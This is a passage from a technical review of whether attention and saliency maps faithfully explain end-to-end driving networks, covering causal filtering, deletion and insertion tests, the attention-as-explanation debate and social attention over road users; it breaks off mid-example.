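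How much dark cells matter in practice has to be measured for each model. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *VLG-Drive* for a planner that applies attention to a grid of 1,530 cells from three cameras. They replaced the features of selected cells with the average for the same camera. Replacing the 5% of cells with the most attention moved the planned path by 0.717 metres on average. Replacing a random 5% moved it by 0.066 metres, and replacing the 5% with the least attention moved it by less than a millimetre.

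The darkest cells therefore contribute almost nothing in this planner. But the test covered only twelve scenes, and it filled the cells with an average feature, which is unremarkable, so the result doesn't show how a pedestrian there would affect the planner. The cells' features also come from two large pretrained models that mix information from across the image, so a bright cell may already contain information about something in a dark part of the picture.

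### A separate map for each driving command

At a junction, the correct steering for an image depends on the route, but Kim and Canny's network receives no route. *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention* (Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with four commands: follow the lane, go straight, turn left and turn right. Each command has its own attention layer and steering layers, on top of shared convolutional layers. The attention layer weights 48 fixed, overlapping rectangles of the image, and the model adds up the weighted features.

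In the driving simulator CARLA, the model completed 84% of the test drives with attention and 69% without it. Some of the gain may come from the rectangles, because the version without attention used the whole image.

In the example frames, attention falls on the left of the image for a left turn and on the right for a right turn. But in *Explaining autonomous driving with visual attention and end-to-end trainable region proposals*, Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) accumulated the five highest-weighted regions per frame over 74,000 frames. With the fixed rectangles, the right side of the road got more attention under every command. Individual frames can still look like the earlier examples, but they are a poor guide to what the model usually does.

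In their 2023 work, Cultrera and colleagues also trained a version that chooses its own regions. Under the training conditions it completed 96.25% of drives, against 93.75% with fixed rectangles, and its attention fell mainly on the centre line, the horizon and the pavements. The two versions drove similarly but produced quite different maps, as also happened with Kim and Canny's penalty. The centre line in CARLA often breaks off at junctions, and Cultrera and colleagues conclude that the model uses these breaks as a cue. That would be useful to know, because the cue might fail on other roads, but they infer it from the maps and did not test it, for example by painting in the missing line.

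Besides selecting regions, the weights in these models may encode position. When Cultrera and colleagues scored each of the 48 rectangles separately in their 2020 model, instead of computing all the scores from all the rectangles together, success on drives with one turn fell from 97% to 47%. They attribute the drop to missing information about where each rectangle lies. Adding up the weighted features discards much of that information, but with joint scoring the pattern of weights can preserve some of it. A high weight may therefore partly reflect a rectangle's position as well as how much its content matters.

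Zhang and colleagues' planner has a single attention mechanism that takes the command as an input, and its attention also follows the route. On left turns, the front-left camera received 36.9% of the attention and the front-right camera 23.6%. On right turns, the front-left camera received 15.1% and the front-right camera 32.8%.

Attention maps can apparently help detect failed drives even if they don't explain the failures. In the 2023 study, Cultrera and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the attention maps. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input and does badly on unusual inputs, so they used its errors to look for failed drives among 600, half of which had failed. This autoencoder scored 71.53 on a measure where chance is about 50, while one trained on the camera frames scored 50.06.

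### Vague maps and the Attentional Bottleneck

Adding attention can reduce a model's performance. In *Attentional Bottleneck*, Kim and Bansal (2020) added ordinary attention to ChauffeurNet, a Waymo planner that takes a drawn top-down view of the scene as input instead of a camera image. The planned paths became less accurate, and the attention maps were vague because they highlighted everything that might be relevant.

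Their remedy forces the attended features through a single vector z:

```
z = Σ_i g(a_i x_i, v_i)
```

Here g is a small network and v_i encodes the position of cell i. The vector z is much smaller than the 50 by 50 grid of features it summarises, so training favours weights that concentrate on a few parts of the grid. Lane geometry and similar map information was hard to compress, and a second branch passes it directly to the planner.

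With this design, the maps were much sparser and the paths slightly more accurate than the original planner's. Kim and Bansal measured sparseness by entropy, −Σ a_i log a_i, which is 0 if one cell has all the weight and about 7.8 if all 2,500 cells share it equally. Because entropy depends only on the weights, a low value means that a map is easy to read but is no evidence that the planner depends on the bright cells.

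Kim and Bansal object that an earlier model with attention over objects also takes in the whole scene, which "may compromise the causality of the attention". The same objection applies to part of their own design, because lane geometry reaches the planner through the second branch regardless of the attention weights. A dark stretch of road on the attention map therefore doesn't show that the planner ignores it. The map is better evidence about other vehicles and pedestrians, since the bottleneck is designed to select among them.

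They also edited some scenes. Removing the vehicles ahead, for example, moved the attention to a stop sign. This shows that the map responds sensibly to changes in the scene, but it does not measure how much the stop sign affects the path.

In other scenes, the map left out the oncoming lanes at a junction. Kim and Bansal suggest that either the planner failed to take the lanes into account or the attention failed to show that it had. The map looks the same in both cases, so an engineer cannot tell from it whether to fix the planner or only the explanation.

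### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, try to get clearer maps by changing the features themselves. They add a training term that rewards feature maps for being active in different places. The term converts each feature map into shares that sum to one, takes the largest share at each position and adds these up. Two maps with shares of (0.9, 0.1) give 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so training favours the second pair. (The full formula also scales each map by its average activation.)

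The term raised an existing model's driving score in CARLA from 53.10 to 61.87. To judge the maps, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn compared the highlighted areas with boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In one town, the map covered 9% of the boxes' area without the term and 30% with it, but only about 2% of the highlighted area lay inside the boxes in either case.

They also report that the amount of saliency correlates with the model's two steering signals at +0.122 and +0.186, compared with −0.223 and −0.060 for the original model. They interpret the positive signs as evidence that the model attends to relevant cues. All four correlations are weak, and a positive sign does not show that the highlighted regions are relevant. The better driving score is more convincing, but it is evidence about the training term rather than the maps.

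Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025), in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, replace the handful of driving commands with the coordinates of the next waypoint. These coordinates determine how much weight each patch of the camera image and the road map gets. Joining all the inputs without this weighting lowered the success rate from 95% to 92%. They describe the attention as identifying the patches that helped the car reach the waypoint, but they tested only how well the car drove. An 11-billion-parameter language model then processes the result before the system outputs steering, so the waypoint's attention is an early step in a long computation.

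The 2026 model in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* avoids the competition that softmax creates between regions. It puts each score through a sigmoid, which returns a value between 0 and 1 regardless of the other scores, so all the weights can be low when nothing in the image matters. The model also gives each feature map a weight as a whole, but a picture of the weights over locations doesn't show these weights. The picture could highlight a traffic light even when the model gives almost no weight to the feature map that responds to its colour.

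### Transformers with many layers of attention

Many current driving models are transformers. They represent each image patch as a vector, called a token, and each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. The planner in VLG-Drive has three layers with eight heads each, and eight queries that gather information for successive half-seconds of the path, so it produces 192 attention maps per frame. The picture shown to a reader depends on how these maps are selected or combined.

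The layers also mix the tokens. Suppose that in the first layer, token B becomes a blend of 60% token A and 40% its previous value, and that in the second layer the output attends only to B. The second layer's map shows only B, although most of what the output received came from A. Attention rollout, which multiplies the weights through the layers, would give A a weight of 0.6.

Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps*, point out that rollout cannot distinguish contributions for a result from contributions against it. Rollout also covers only self-attention, in which tokens in one set attend to each other, whereas detectors usually also use cross-attention, in which tokens in one set attend to tokens in another.

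One study examined a transformer that detects objects in images from six cameras. For a pedestrian, each of its six layers weighted a different part of the body. The study compared ways of combining the layers by masking the most highlighted pixels first and measuring how quickly detection got worse. Taking the maximum over all layers and heads was among the best methods, along with a version of Grad-CAM. The last layer alone did worse, though still better than a random map. So a map of the last layer can accurately show that layer's attention and still miss much of what the detection depends on.

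Beemelmanns and colleagues also combined trained convolutional layers with an untrained transformer. The maps were very noisy, but some relevant objects still stood out. Such a map may therefore look sensible partly because of the image features rather than anything the attention has learned.

Nagendra Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026), in *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, changed the attention in Alpamayo-R1 directly. They added up to 4 to the attention scores of the tokens that showed one vehicle ahead. Adding 4 multiplies a token's term in the softmax by about 55, so a vehicle with 1% of the weight would rise to about 36%. Across 50 simulated lane-change scenes, doing this in the last eight of the main network's 36 layers moved the planned path by about 17 centimetres on average.

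Changing the attention in only the first eight layers moved the path by 2.0 centimetres, while changing it in all 36 moved the path by 67.6 centimetres. Equally bright patches in an early and a late layer can evidently have very different effects. The path also tended to shift towards the vehicle that received the extra attention, whereas someone who saw that vehicle light up on an attention map would probably have concluded that the car was keeping clear of it.

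## Whether the highlighted regions influence the output

The most direct way to test whether a highlighted region affects the output is to remove it and run the network again. Kim and Canny built this step into their steering system and called it causal filtering. It discarded more than half of the regions their attention maps had highlighted.

### The causal filter

The filter works on a short run of frames:

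1. Sample 500 points at random from the attention map, with more points where the weights are higher. Time serves as a third coordinate, so a cluster can extend over several frames.
2. Group the points with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins closely packed points into clusters and discards isolated ones as outliers.
3. In each frame, draw the convex hull of each cluster, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains all its points.
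4. Set every pixel inside the hull to zero, which turns the patch black, and run the network again.
5. Keep the cluster on the map if the steering prediction gets worse without it, and delete it otherwise.

A region with 2% of the attention gets about 10 of the 500 points. Fainter regions may get too few points to form a cluster, in which case the filter never tests them.

Kim and Canny found that 62% of the clusters in the Comma.ai recordings and 58% in the Hyundai recordings (HCE) were "spurious". Their explanation is that attention must pass every candidate to the later layers to judge, much as a person notices something at the edge of their vision and then looks straight at it. This is a reasonable account of why the attention maps highlight bushes, but Kim and Canny did not test it, for example by counting how many of the deleted clusters lay on roadside vegetation.

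The clusters labelled "spurious" are regions that the network attends to but does not use. This is nearly the opposite of a spurious dependence, in which the network does use the region. If a network steers by a row of parked cars that happens to follow the kerb, blacking out the cars makes its steering worse, so the filter keeps them on the attention map.

### Worse steering is not the same as changed steering

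As Kim and Canny describe the procedure, it measures a loss of accuracy, meaning how much further the prediction moves from what the human driver did. That can differ a lot from the change in the output. Suppose the driver steered 2 degrees and the network predicts 4, an error of 2 degrees:

| Prediction with the region blacked out | Change in output | New error | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
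| 0° | 4° | 2° | Delete |
| 2.5° | 1.5° | 0.5° | Delete |
| 5° | 1° | 3° | Keep |

The filter keeps only the region with the smallest influence. The second row is the most worrying for an engineer. That region was making the network's steering worse, so the filter removes it from the map.

Elsewhere in the paper, Kim and Canny describe the filter as finding the regions that influence the output. The right comparison for that purpose is with the network's original prediction. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) makes this comparison for DAVE-2, an NVIDIA steering network, and reports both the mean squared change and the largest change. Kim and Canny also do not say how much worse the steering must get before a cluster counts as causal, and the 62% and 58% figures depend on that threshold.

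The paper describes the masking as setting a cluster's attention weights to zero in the introduction, but as setting its pixels to zero in the method section. If the weights are set to zero, neighbouring cells can still respond to the region because their image patches overlap with it. Setting the pixels to zero removes the region's contents from every cell's input, but it also changes the attention scores, so weight moves to other parts of the image.

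### Redundant evidence

Masking one region at a time fails when the network has two sources for the same information. Take a network that can keep its lane by either line, with each line's signal at 1 when the line is visible:

```
output = max(left line, right line)

both visible      max(1, 1) = 1
left removed      max(0, 1) = 1
right removed     max(1, 0) = 1
both removed      max(0, 0) = 0
```

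Removing either line alone doesn't change this network's output, but removing both does. The filter would therefore delete both lines from the map, even though they are all the network steers by. The Hyundai recordings are all of highways, where such duplicates are common, so some of the 58% may well have been redundant rather than unused.

The network's memory is another possible source of redundancy if the filter blacks out a car in the current frame only.

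Masking every combination of regions would reveal the redundancy, but ten regions have 1,024 combinations, and each requires a separate run of the network. Shapley values average the effect of a part of the input over such combinations, and researchers have applied them to trajectory predictors.

### Insertion and deletion

Kim and Canny test separate regions. Two common tests, deletion and insertion, instead score a whole map by how well it ranks the pixels. In deletion, the tester removes pixels from the image in the map's order, starting with the most important, and records the output after each step. Insertion starts from an empty image and puts the most important pixels back first. For a classifier with probability p for its predicted class, the scores are averages over the steps:

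```
deletion  = average of p(image with the top-ranked share replaced)     lower is better
insertion = average of p(image with only the top-ranked share kept)    higher is better
```

Suppose an image has four regions and a classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.8. A tester removes the regions one at a time, starting with the one a map highlights most, and averages the probabilities after each removal to get the map's deletion score. If one map's order gives 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, its score is 0.125. If another map's order gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its score is 0.45. The first map is better on this test because removing the regions it ranks highest lowers the probability sooner. A steering network has no class probability, so a tester would record how far the steering moves from its original value.

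Insertion and deletion tests handle redundancy better than single masks do. In the lane-line example, insertion restores the full output as soon as either line is back, and deletion removes it once both lines are gone. But neither score can show that the lines were interchangeable, because each test adds or removes regions in only one order.

Such tests are useful because people can easily prefer the wrong explanation. Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* that an evaluation that doesn't measure fidelity may reward explanations that merely satisfy people. They found that explanations built from whole objects did better than pixel maps on both fidelity and persuasiveness.

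### What to put in place of a removed region

Most networks need a value at every position in an image, so a tester who removes pixels usually has to replace them. Kim and Canny replaced them with black. Recent work uses many other replacements. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses a heavily blurred copy of the image. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the average colour in one test, and in another it uses noisy linear imputation, which interpolates the missing pixels from their neighbours and adds some noise. *READ* (2026), which explains video models, either fills the gap with the average of the clip or drops the removed patches from the model's input.

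The choice of filling matters because a network may respond to the filling as well as to the loss of the original content. A black polygon on the road is unlike anything in ordinary driving footage, and the network might treat it as a dark car or a deep shadow. The steering would then change even if the network had ignored the original content, and the filter would wrongly keep the region. Redundancy can make the filter wrongly remove regions, so we can't tell whether 62% is too high or too low.

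Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 saliency methods on an image classifier, using 11 fillings that included noise, single values and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly with the filling, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a filling that suits it.

Even in a simple linear model, which input matters more can depend on how the inputs are changed. Take f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ with the input (1, 4). Replacing x₁ with zero lowers the output by 3, and replacing x₂ with zero lowers it by 8, so x₂ matters more. But if we add the same small amount of noise to each input, x₁ has the larger effect because its coefficient is larger. Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. Integrated gradients is among the methods that get the best possible deletion score when inputs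 are replaced with zeros, and the plain gradient is among them when noise is added instead. Neither answer is wrong, since the first is about removing an input and the second is about disturbing it slightly.

Insertion rankings were much more stable across fillings, but Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring, because on average about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far from the training data, as judged by the classifier's own features. A map could therefore score well mainly by quickly making a strange, nearly empty image look more normal to the classifier. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. Kim and Canny's filter is closer to deletion in this respect, because it leaves most of the frame intact.

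Picard and colleagues found a trade-off in which more natural-looking fillings removed less information. They also consider generative models that paint in a realistic background. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, such a model will replace snow with more snow, leaving the evidence in place. For a driving network, it could likewise continue a lane line through the gap. Picard and colleagues instead propose filling the region with an image optimised so that the classifier's last layer receives only zeros. This improves on the trade-off but requires computing a new image for every network.

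Transformers allow another kind of removal. A tester can block a patch inside the attention computation, so that the model never receives it and no filling is necessary. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared this with three fillings on a classifier of breast scans. These are deletion scores, where lower is better and the random column shows what happens with patches removed in random order. Gradient Attention Rollout combines rollout with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM:

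| Removal | Random | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Blocked in attention | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

The saliency methods hardly differ from random removal when black patches are used, probably because any black patch disrupts the classifier, but they differ greatly from it when attention is blocked. Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking of the methods changes with the filling, but the evidence for this is weaker because the two best methods swap places by margins well within their confidence intervals.

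The random column is a useful control for driving too. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a framework for testing driving systems, can disturb the most salient pixels of a camera image, the least salient ones or an equal number of random ones. Kim and Canny report no such comparison, so we don't know how often blacking out an arbitrary patch of the same size would also have made the steering worse.

### Searching for the smallest change

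Instead of removing a region, one can search for a small change to the image that alters the steering, and then look at where the change falls. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, draw their maps this way. They want to know whether a network relies on the same evidence in a real frame as in its simulated copy. Starting from the image x, they adjust the pixels to find an image x' that makes the following sum small:

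```
(s(x') − target)² + w · mean|x' − x| + λ · roughness(x')

map = |x' − x|, averaged over the colour channels
```

Here s is the network's steering value, and the target differs from the original steering by 0.1. The second term keeps x' close to x, and the third reduces speckle. The selected image is the one that differs least from the original among those that achieve at least 80% of the intended change.

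This avoids black patches, and it can handle some redundancy because the search may change several regions at once. To lower max(left line, right line), the search has to fade both lines, so both should appear on the map. However, x' may not look like a possible road scene. The map also shows where changes most easily alter the network's output, and these may not be the regions that support the current steering.

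Safaei and colleagues call the maps a "diagnostic approximation" of what an intervention would reveal, not proof of a causal model. They also ran a control that most saliency studies lack, using a network whose evidence they knew in advance. They trained one copy of the steering network to read the steering from the brightness of a small patch in the top left of the image. A second copy saw the same kind of patch, but with uninformative brightness, so it had to use the road. On 60 test frames, they set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network. The share of the map's total that fell inside the patch was 3.5 times chance for the patch-reading copy and 0.7 times chance for the road-reading copy.

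So the method can detect a wrong reason behind a normal-looking output, at least when that reason is a patch well away from the road. The tests did not include patches that overlap with the road, which would be harder to tell apart from it.

Safaei and colleagues also measured how far each network's evidence shifted between real and simulated frames, using both their own maps and plain gradients. The two measurements had a rank correlation of 0.874 for a network that marks the drivable area, but only 0.128 for the steering network. The size of the shift in a steering network's evidence therefore depends heavily on the method used, and they recommend their maps for screening many scenes, not for precise scores.

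### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers who work on language models have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain predictions, and several of their experiments apply to driving. In *Attention is not Explanation*, which began the argument, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both ideas mainly on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a memory of earlier words, much as Kim and Canny's network does with frames.

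The first test compared the ranking of words by attention with their ranking by gradients, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 if they agree on only half. On film reviews, τ averaged 0.37, meaning the rankings agreed on roughly 68% of pairs. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, it was about 0.1. Ranking words by how much the output changed when each was deleted gave similarly weak agreement with attention, but considerably better agreement with the gradients.

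For the second test, they kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling them at random often barely affected the prediction. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the predicted score was 0.01 both times. Changing the weights did change the output in some cases, such as when the network recognised diabetes in hospital notes, probably because a few words are decisive there.

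Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not a definitive measure of importance either, and that the network's own attention layer might never produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) based their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, on the second point. They found the correlation results convincing, but objected that a network learns its attention layer together with all its other layers, so weights found separately for each review, outside the network, are not a rival explanation. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

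They proposed several tests. First they trained networks with all the attention weights fixed to be equal. On news topics, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy up to 1) barely changed, from 0.964 with learned attention to 0.960. On diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They concluded that a task that doesn't need attention is unsuitable for testing whether attention explains anything. Then they retrained networks from different random starting values to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. On diabetes, the weights for negative cases already varied a lot, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights less remarkable.

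Finally, they trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while attending elsewhere. This worked, though the weights could not move as far as in Jain and Wallace's search. To find out whether the new weights were as informative as the old ones, they used them to guide a simpler network that sees each word without its context. These are its F1 scores:

| Task | Equal weights | Original attention | Imitator's attention |
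|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentiment, short texts | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Sentiment, film reviews | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the original weights were much better guides, so they contain information about which words matter. This is good evidence that attention weights aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't establish that they are faithful for a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the imitators are a reason for caution when looking for one true explanation in attention weights.

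Later results mostly support a middle position. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is far from a fail-safe guide. Gradients were often better than the size of the weights at predicting which weights would matter. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that models could be trained to imitate the original while using different attention for text classification, but not for answering questions or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *There is More to Attention* (2025) still describes the debate as ongoing for image transformers, and tries to improve attention maps by statistical filtering. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) interprets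 the history as a shift from examining attention weights to intervening on the parts of the model that compute them.

### From text classifiers to driving

The finding of weak correlation is the most applicable to driving networks. Jain and Wallace found much stronger agreement, with τ around 0.65 on film reviews, in simple networks that process each word separately before attention. They suspect that agreement is weaker in recurrent networks because each word's features already contain information about the other words. Driving networks also mix their inputs before attention, through overlapping image patches or transformer layers. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) found the same weak agreement in image classifiers, over 10,000 test images.

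The argument from alternative weights applies only partly to driving models. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that matching a prediction is easy when about 179 weights, one for each word of an average film review, feed into a single number. Kim and Canny's network has 200 weights and also a single output, so it leaves just as much room for alternatives. But text classifiers squash their final score into the range from 0 to 1, which hides changes near the ends. A raw score of −4.6 becomes 0.01, and −5.6 becomes 0.004, a difference small enough for Jain and Wallace to count the two outputs as the same. Steering values usually aren't squashed this way, so the effect of changing the weights should be easier to see. If a planner outputs a whole path, its output is probably even harder to match with different weights, because every point has to match.

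Redundancy also complicates the argument. If two lane lines both give a value of 3, their weighted sum is 3 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. The output stays the same because the values are equal, so the network may still depend on both lines.

Kim and Canny's comparison of networks with and without attention is a rough counterpart to Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights. Removing attention made a clear difference only on the Hyundai recordings, so by Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, the Hyundai network is the better one for studying what attention explains. Wiegreffe and Pinter's comparison across random starting values could also show how much Kim and Canny's maps vary by chance.

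Direct interventions on driving models support attention as an explanation somewhat more than the text experiments do. In the planner VLG-Drive, for example, replacing the most attended cells moved the path much further than replacing random ones, but this does not show whether any single highly attended cell matters.

### What a passed test establishes

A saliency map can score very well on these tests and still misrepresent how the network reached its original output. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) searched directly for the pixels that give the highest insertion score, and got better scores than established saliency methods. But the maps from this unrestricted search were noisy fragments, and the method could even produce the desired prediction from an entirely black image. Training a saliency method on the test scores is still a practical idea that others pursue,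 for example in *Learn to Rank* (2026).

They then checked whether the network was still using the same internal features. For each original image, they found the feature maps that supported the prediction by switching them off one after another until the probability had halved. They ran the insertion test again with these feature maps switched off, and the unrestricted maps kept about 80% of their score. The network had evidently reached the same prediction from the altered images using other features. A steering network could likewise use the kerb when a tester blacks out the lane lines, though these experiments were all on image classifiers.

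A passed test shows that a region influences the output for that input and that kind of change. Suppose blacking out the car ahead lowers the braking command from 0.8 to 0.1. Moving the car sideways, as NVIDIA's researchers did with the salient regions in PilotNet's images, may have a different effect. Blacking out the same car a second later, when a traffic light is in view, may also have a different effect.

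## Social attention and graph attention over other road users

Blacking out a car in a camera image leaves a black patch that may itself affect the network. Many planners and trajectory predictors avoid this problem because their input is a list of road users with positions and speeds, so a tester can remove a car by deleting its entry. Attention over such a list produces one weight per road user, so it's clear which road user each weight belongs to, but a large weight still doesn't show how that road user affects the output.

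### From crowds to graphs

A list of road users is an awkward input for an ordinary neural network because its length changes from moment to moment, while the network takes a fixed number of inputs. The order of the list is also arbitrary, and the vehicle should drive the same way whichever car is listed first. An ordinary network has separate parameters for each position in the list, so it would have to learn this from examples, and 14 neighbours can appear in about 87 billion orders. Attention handles both difficulties because it applies the same functions to every agent and adds up the weighted results, and a sum can have any number of terms in any order.

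An early use of social attention was forecasting how people walk through crowds. Previous models considered only people within a fixed neighbourhood. In *Social Attention*, Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) argued that distance is a poor guide to who affects a person's path. If two people approach each other from the ends of a long hallway and one starts running, the other will adjust their path well before the runner is close. Their model is a graph in which each person is a node and an edge joins every pair. For each person, the model scores the edges to all other people and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. Its average error was 0.30 metres, compared with 0.37 for a model with a fixed neighbourhood.

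Vemula and colleagues drew the attention weights as circles around people. In one scene, everyone else was too far away to matter, and the weights were equal. Softmax weights can't all be low, so equal weights are the closest the model can come to marking everyone as unimportant. In other scenes, the model gave high weights to distant people who could have had no influence, and almost no weight to closer, more important people. The circles don't show whether the forecasts depended on the wrong people, and Vemula and colleagues left the reason for these weights to future work.

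Circle sizes are also hard to compare between scenes, because the model multiplies each score by the number of neighbours. If two neighbours' scores differ by 0.5 before this multiplication, the larger weight is 2.7 times the smaller in a scene with two neighbours and about 148 times the smaller in a scene with ten.

Graph attention networks use the same idea for graphs of any kind. In traffic, the nodes are agents and the learned weights sit on the edges between them. *From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the standard form, in which each node also has an edge to itself:

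```
score_ij  = LeakyReLU(a · [W h_i, W h_j])
weight_ij = exp(score_ij) / sum over neighbours k of exp(score_ik)
new h_i   = σ(sum over neighbours j of weight_ij W h_j)
```

Here h_i holds the features of agent i, W and a are learned, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers but never changes the order of two numbers. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) uses this method to model "who each vehicle looks at". But before LeakyReLU, the score is the sum of a term that depends only on i and a term that depends only on j, so all vehicles with the same neighbours must rank them in the same order. A car turning left and a car going straight on would have the same top neighbour if they shared the same neighbours.

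*GraphToolbox* (2026) reports an example of this in a network that forecasts electricity demand in French regions. Ten regions with the same neighbours had practically identical weights on every test day. Adding a measure of similarity between each pair of regions made the weights differ. The new weights largely followed that measure, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but the forecasts did not improve. A traffic model can avoid the restriction in the same way, for example by including the distance between two cars in the score.

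Recent traffic models compute far more attention weights than a picture can show, as do transformers for camera images. The lane-change predictor in *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention* (2026) runs eight attention heads in three rounds for each of 30 frames, so it computes 720 weights for one neighbour's effect on one vehicle.

Researchers still use such weights as explanations. In *Towards Consistent and Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Attention* (2024), thicker, redder lines mark higher weights. In one scene, a car waits for pedestrians to cross, and the thickest line leads to the slower pedestrian. The paper interprets this as a sign that the forecast considers that pedestrian. *VISTA* (2025), a model of pedestrian movement, goes further and describes shifts in the weights as "a clear rationale for each prediction".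 Both readings are plausible, but confirming them would require changing or removing the pedestrian to see whether the prediction changes.

### Ego-attention at a crossing

For driving decisions, the best-known design is the ego-attention network that Leurent and Mercat (2019), in *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, trained to cross a simulated junction. It computes weights only from the ego vehicle's point of view:

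1. One shared encoder turns each vehicle's position, velocity and heading into a feature vector.
2. A learned matrix turns the ego vehicle's features into a query, a list of 32 numbers.
3. Two more matrices turn every vehicle's features, including the ego vehicle's, into a key and a value.
4. The network multiplies the query with each key, number by number, and adds up the products. It divides each sum by √32, which keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists, and a softmax turns them into weights.
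5. It adds up the values, each scaled by its weight.
6. A second head repeats steps 2 to 5 with its own matrices. A further layer combines the two results, and the network adds the combination to the ego vehicle's encoding from step 1.
7. A decoder estimates the future reward for slowing down, keeping the same speed or speeding up, and the car does whichever scores best.

With the query as Q, the keys as K, the values as V and the length of a key as d_k, steps 4 and 5 are:

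```
output = softmax(Q K^T / √d_k) V
```

The junction had up to 15 vehicles. The ego vehicle had to turn left, and its steering was automatic. It received a reward of 1 for driving at full speed and −5 for a collision. Leurent and Mercat compared the network with two others of about the same size, one that took the list of vehicles directly, padded with zeros to a fixed length, and one that took a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each two metres square. They trained all three for 4,000 episodes with each of 120 random seeds.

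The list network learned to accelerate and often crashed. The grid network learned to brake but usually waited until the junction was completely clear. The attention network slowed down when necessary but also used gaps in the traffic, and it earned clearly more reward. With 120 seeds, this difference is unlikely to be luck. However, the comparison doesn't show how much the attention weights helped, because the attention network also had a shared encoder and didn't depend on the order in which vehicles were listed. A control with equal weights for all vehicles would have had both of these advantages too. Wiegreffe and Pinter used such a control for text, but Leurent and Mercat did not.

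In the visualisation, lines connect the ego vehicle to every other vehicle, with a width proportional to the attention weight and a different colour for each head. One head concentrated on vehicles coming from the left, and the other on vehicles in front and to the right. Weights tended to rise as vehicles got closer. In one scene, the ego vehicle had stopped for an approaching car whose destination was unclear. As soon as the car's heading showed that it was turning right, its weight dropped and the ego vehicle accelerated.

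This timing is suggestive, but the car's heading is an input to the whole network, so the same change in heading could have both lowered the weight and changed the decision through the car's value vector. To separate the two effects, one would have to hold the weight at its old level while the car turned.

*Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* (Wan, Li and Kusari, 2024) used the same kind of attention on a simulated three-lane highway. One head spread its weight over all the neighbouring vehicles, and the other concentrated on the vehicle directly ahead. The weight on the leading vehicle in the target lane again rose as that vehicle got closer. During a lane change to the left, weight moved from the vehicle ahead to the leading vehicle in the new lane.

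Wan and colleagues also present graphs of which vehicles "causally" affect the lane change. They calculate them from correlations between attention weights in the ten seconds before the change, not by removing or moving vehicles. Because a larger weight on one vehicle leaves less for the others, the weights can be correlated even if the vehicles don't affect each other. An arrow in such a graph may be worth testing, but it isn't evidence that the car would have acted differently without that vehicle.

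### Weight, contribution and the effect of removal

A vehicle's weight can differ from its effect. For example, if three other vehicles have scores of 2, 1 and 0 in one head, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first vehicle leaves, the other two weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27, although nothing about those vehicles has changed.

Now suppose that their values, each reduced to a single number, are 0.1, 4 and 0. The head's output is about 1.05.

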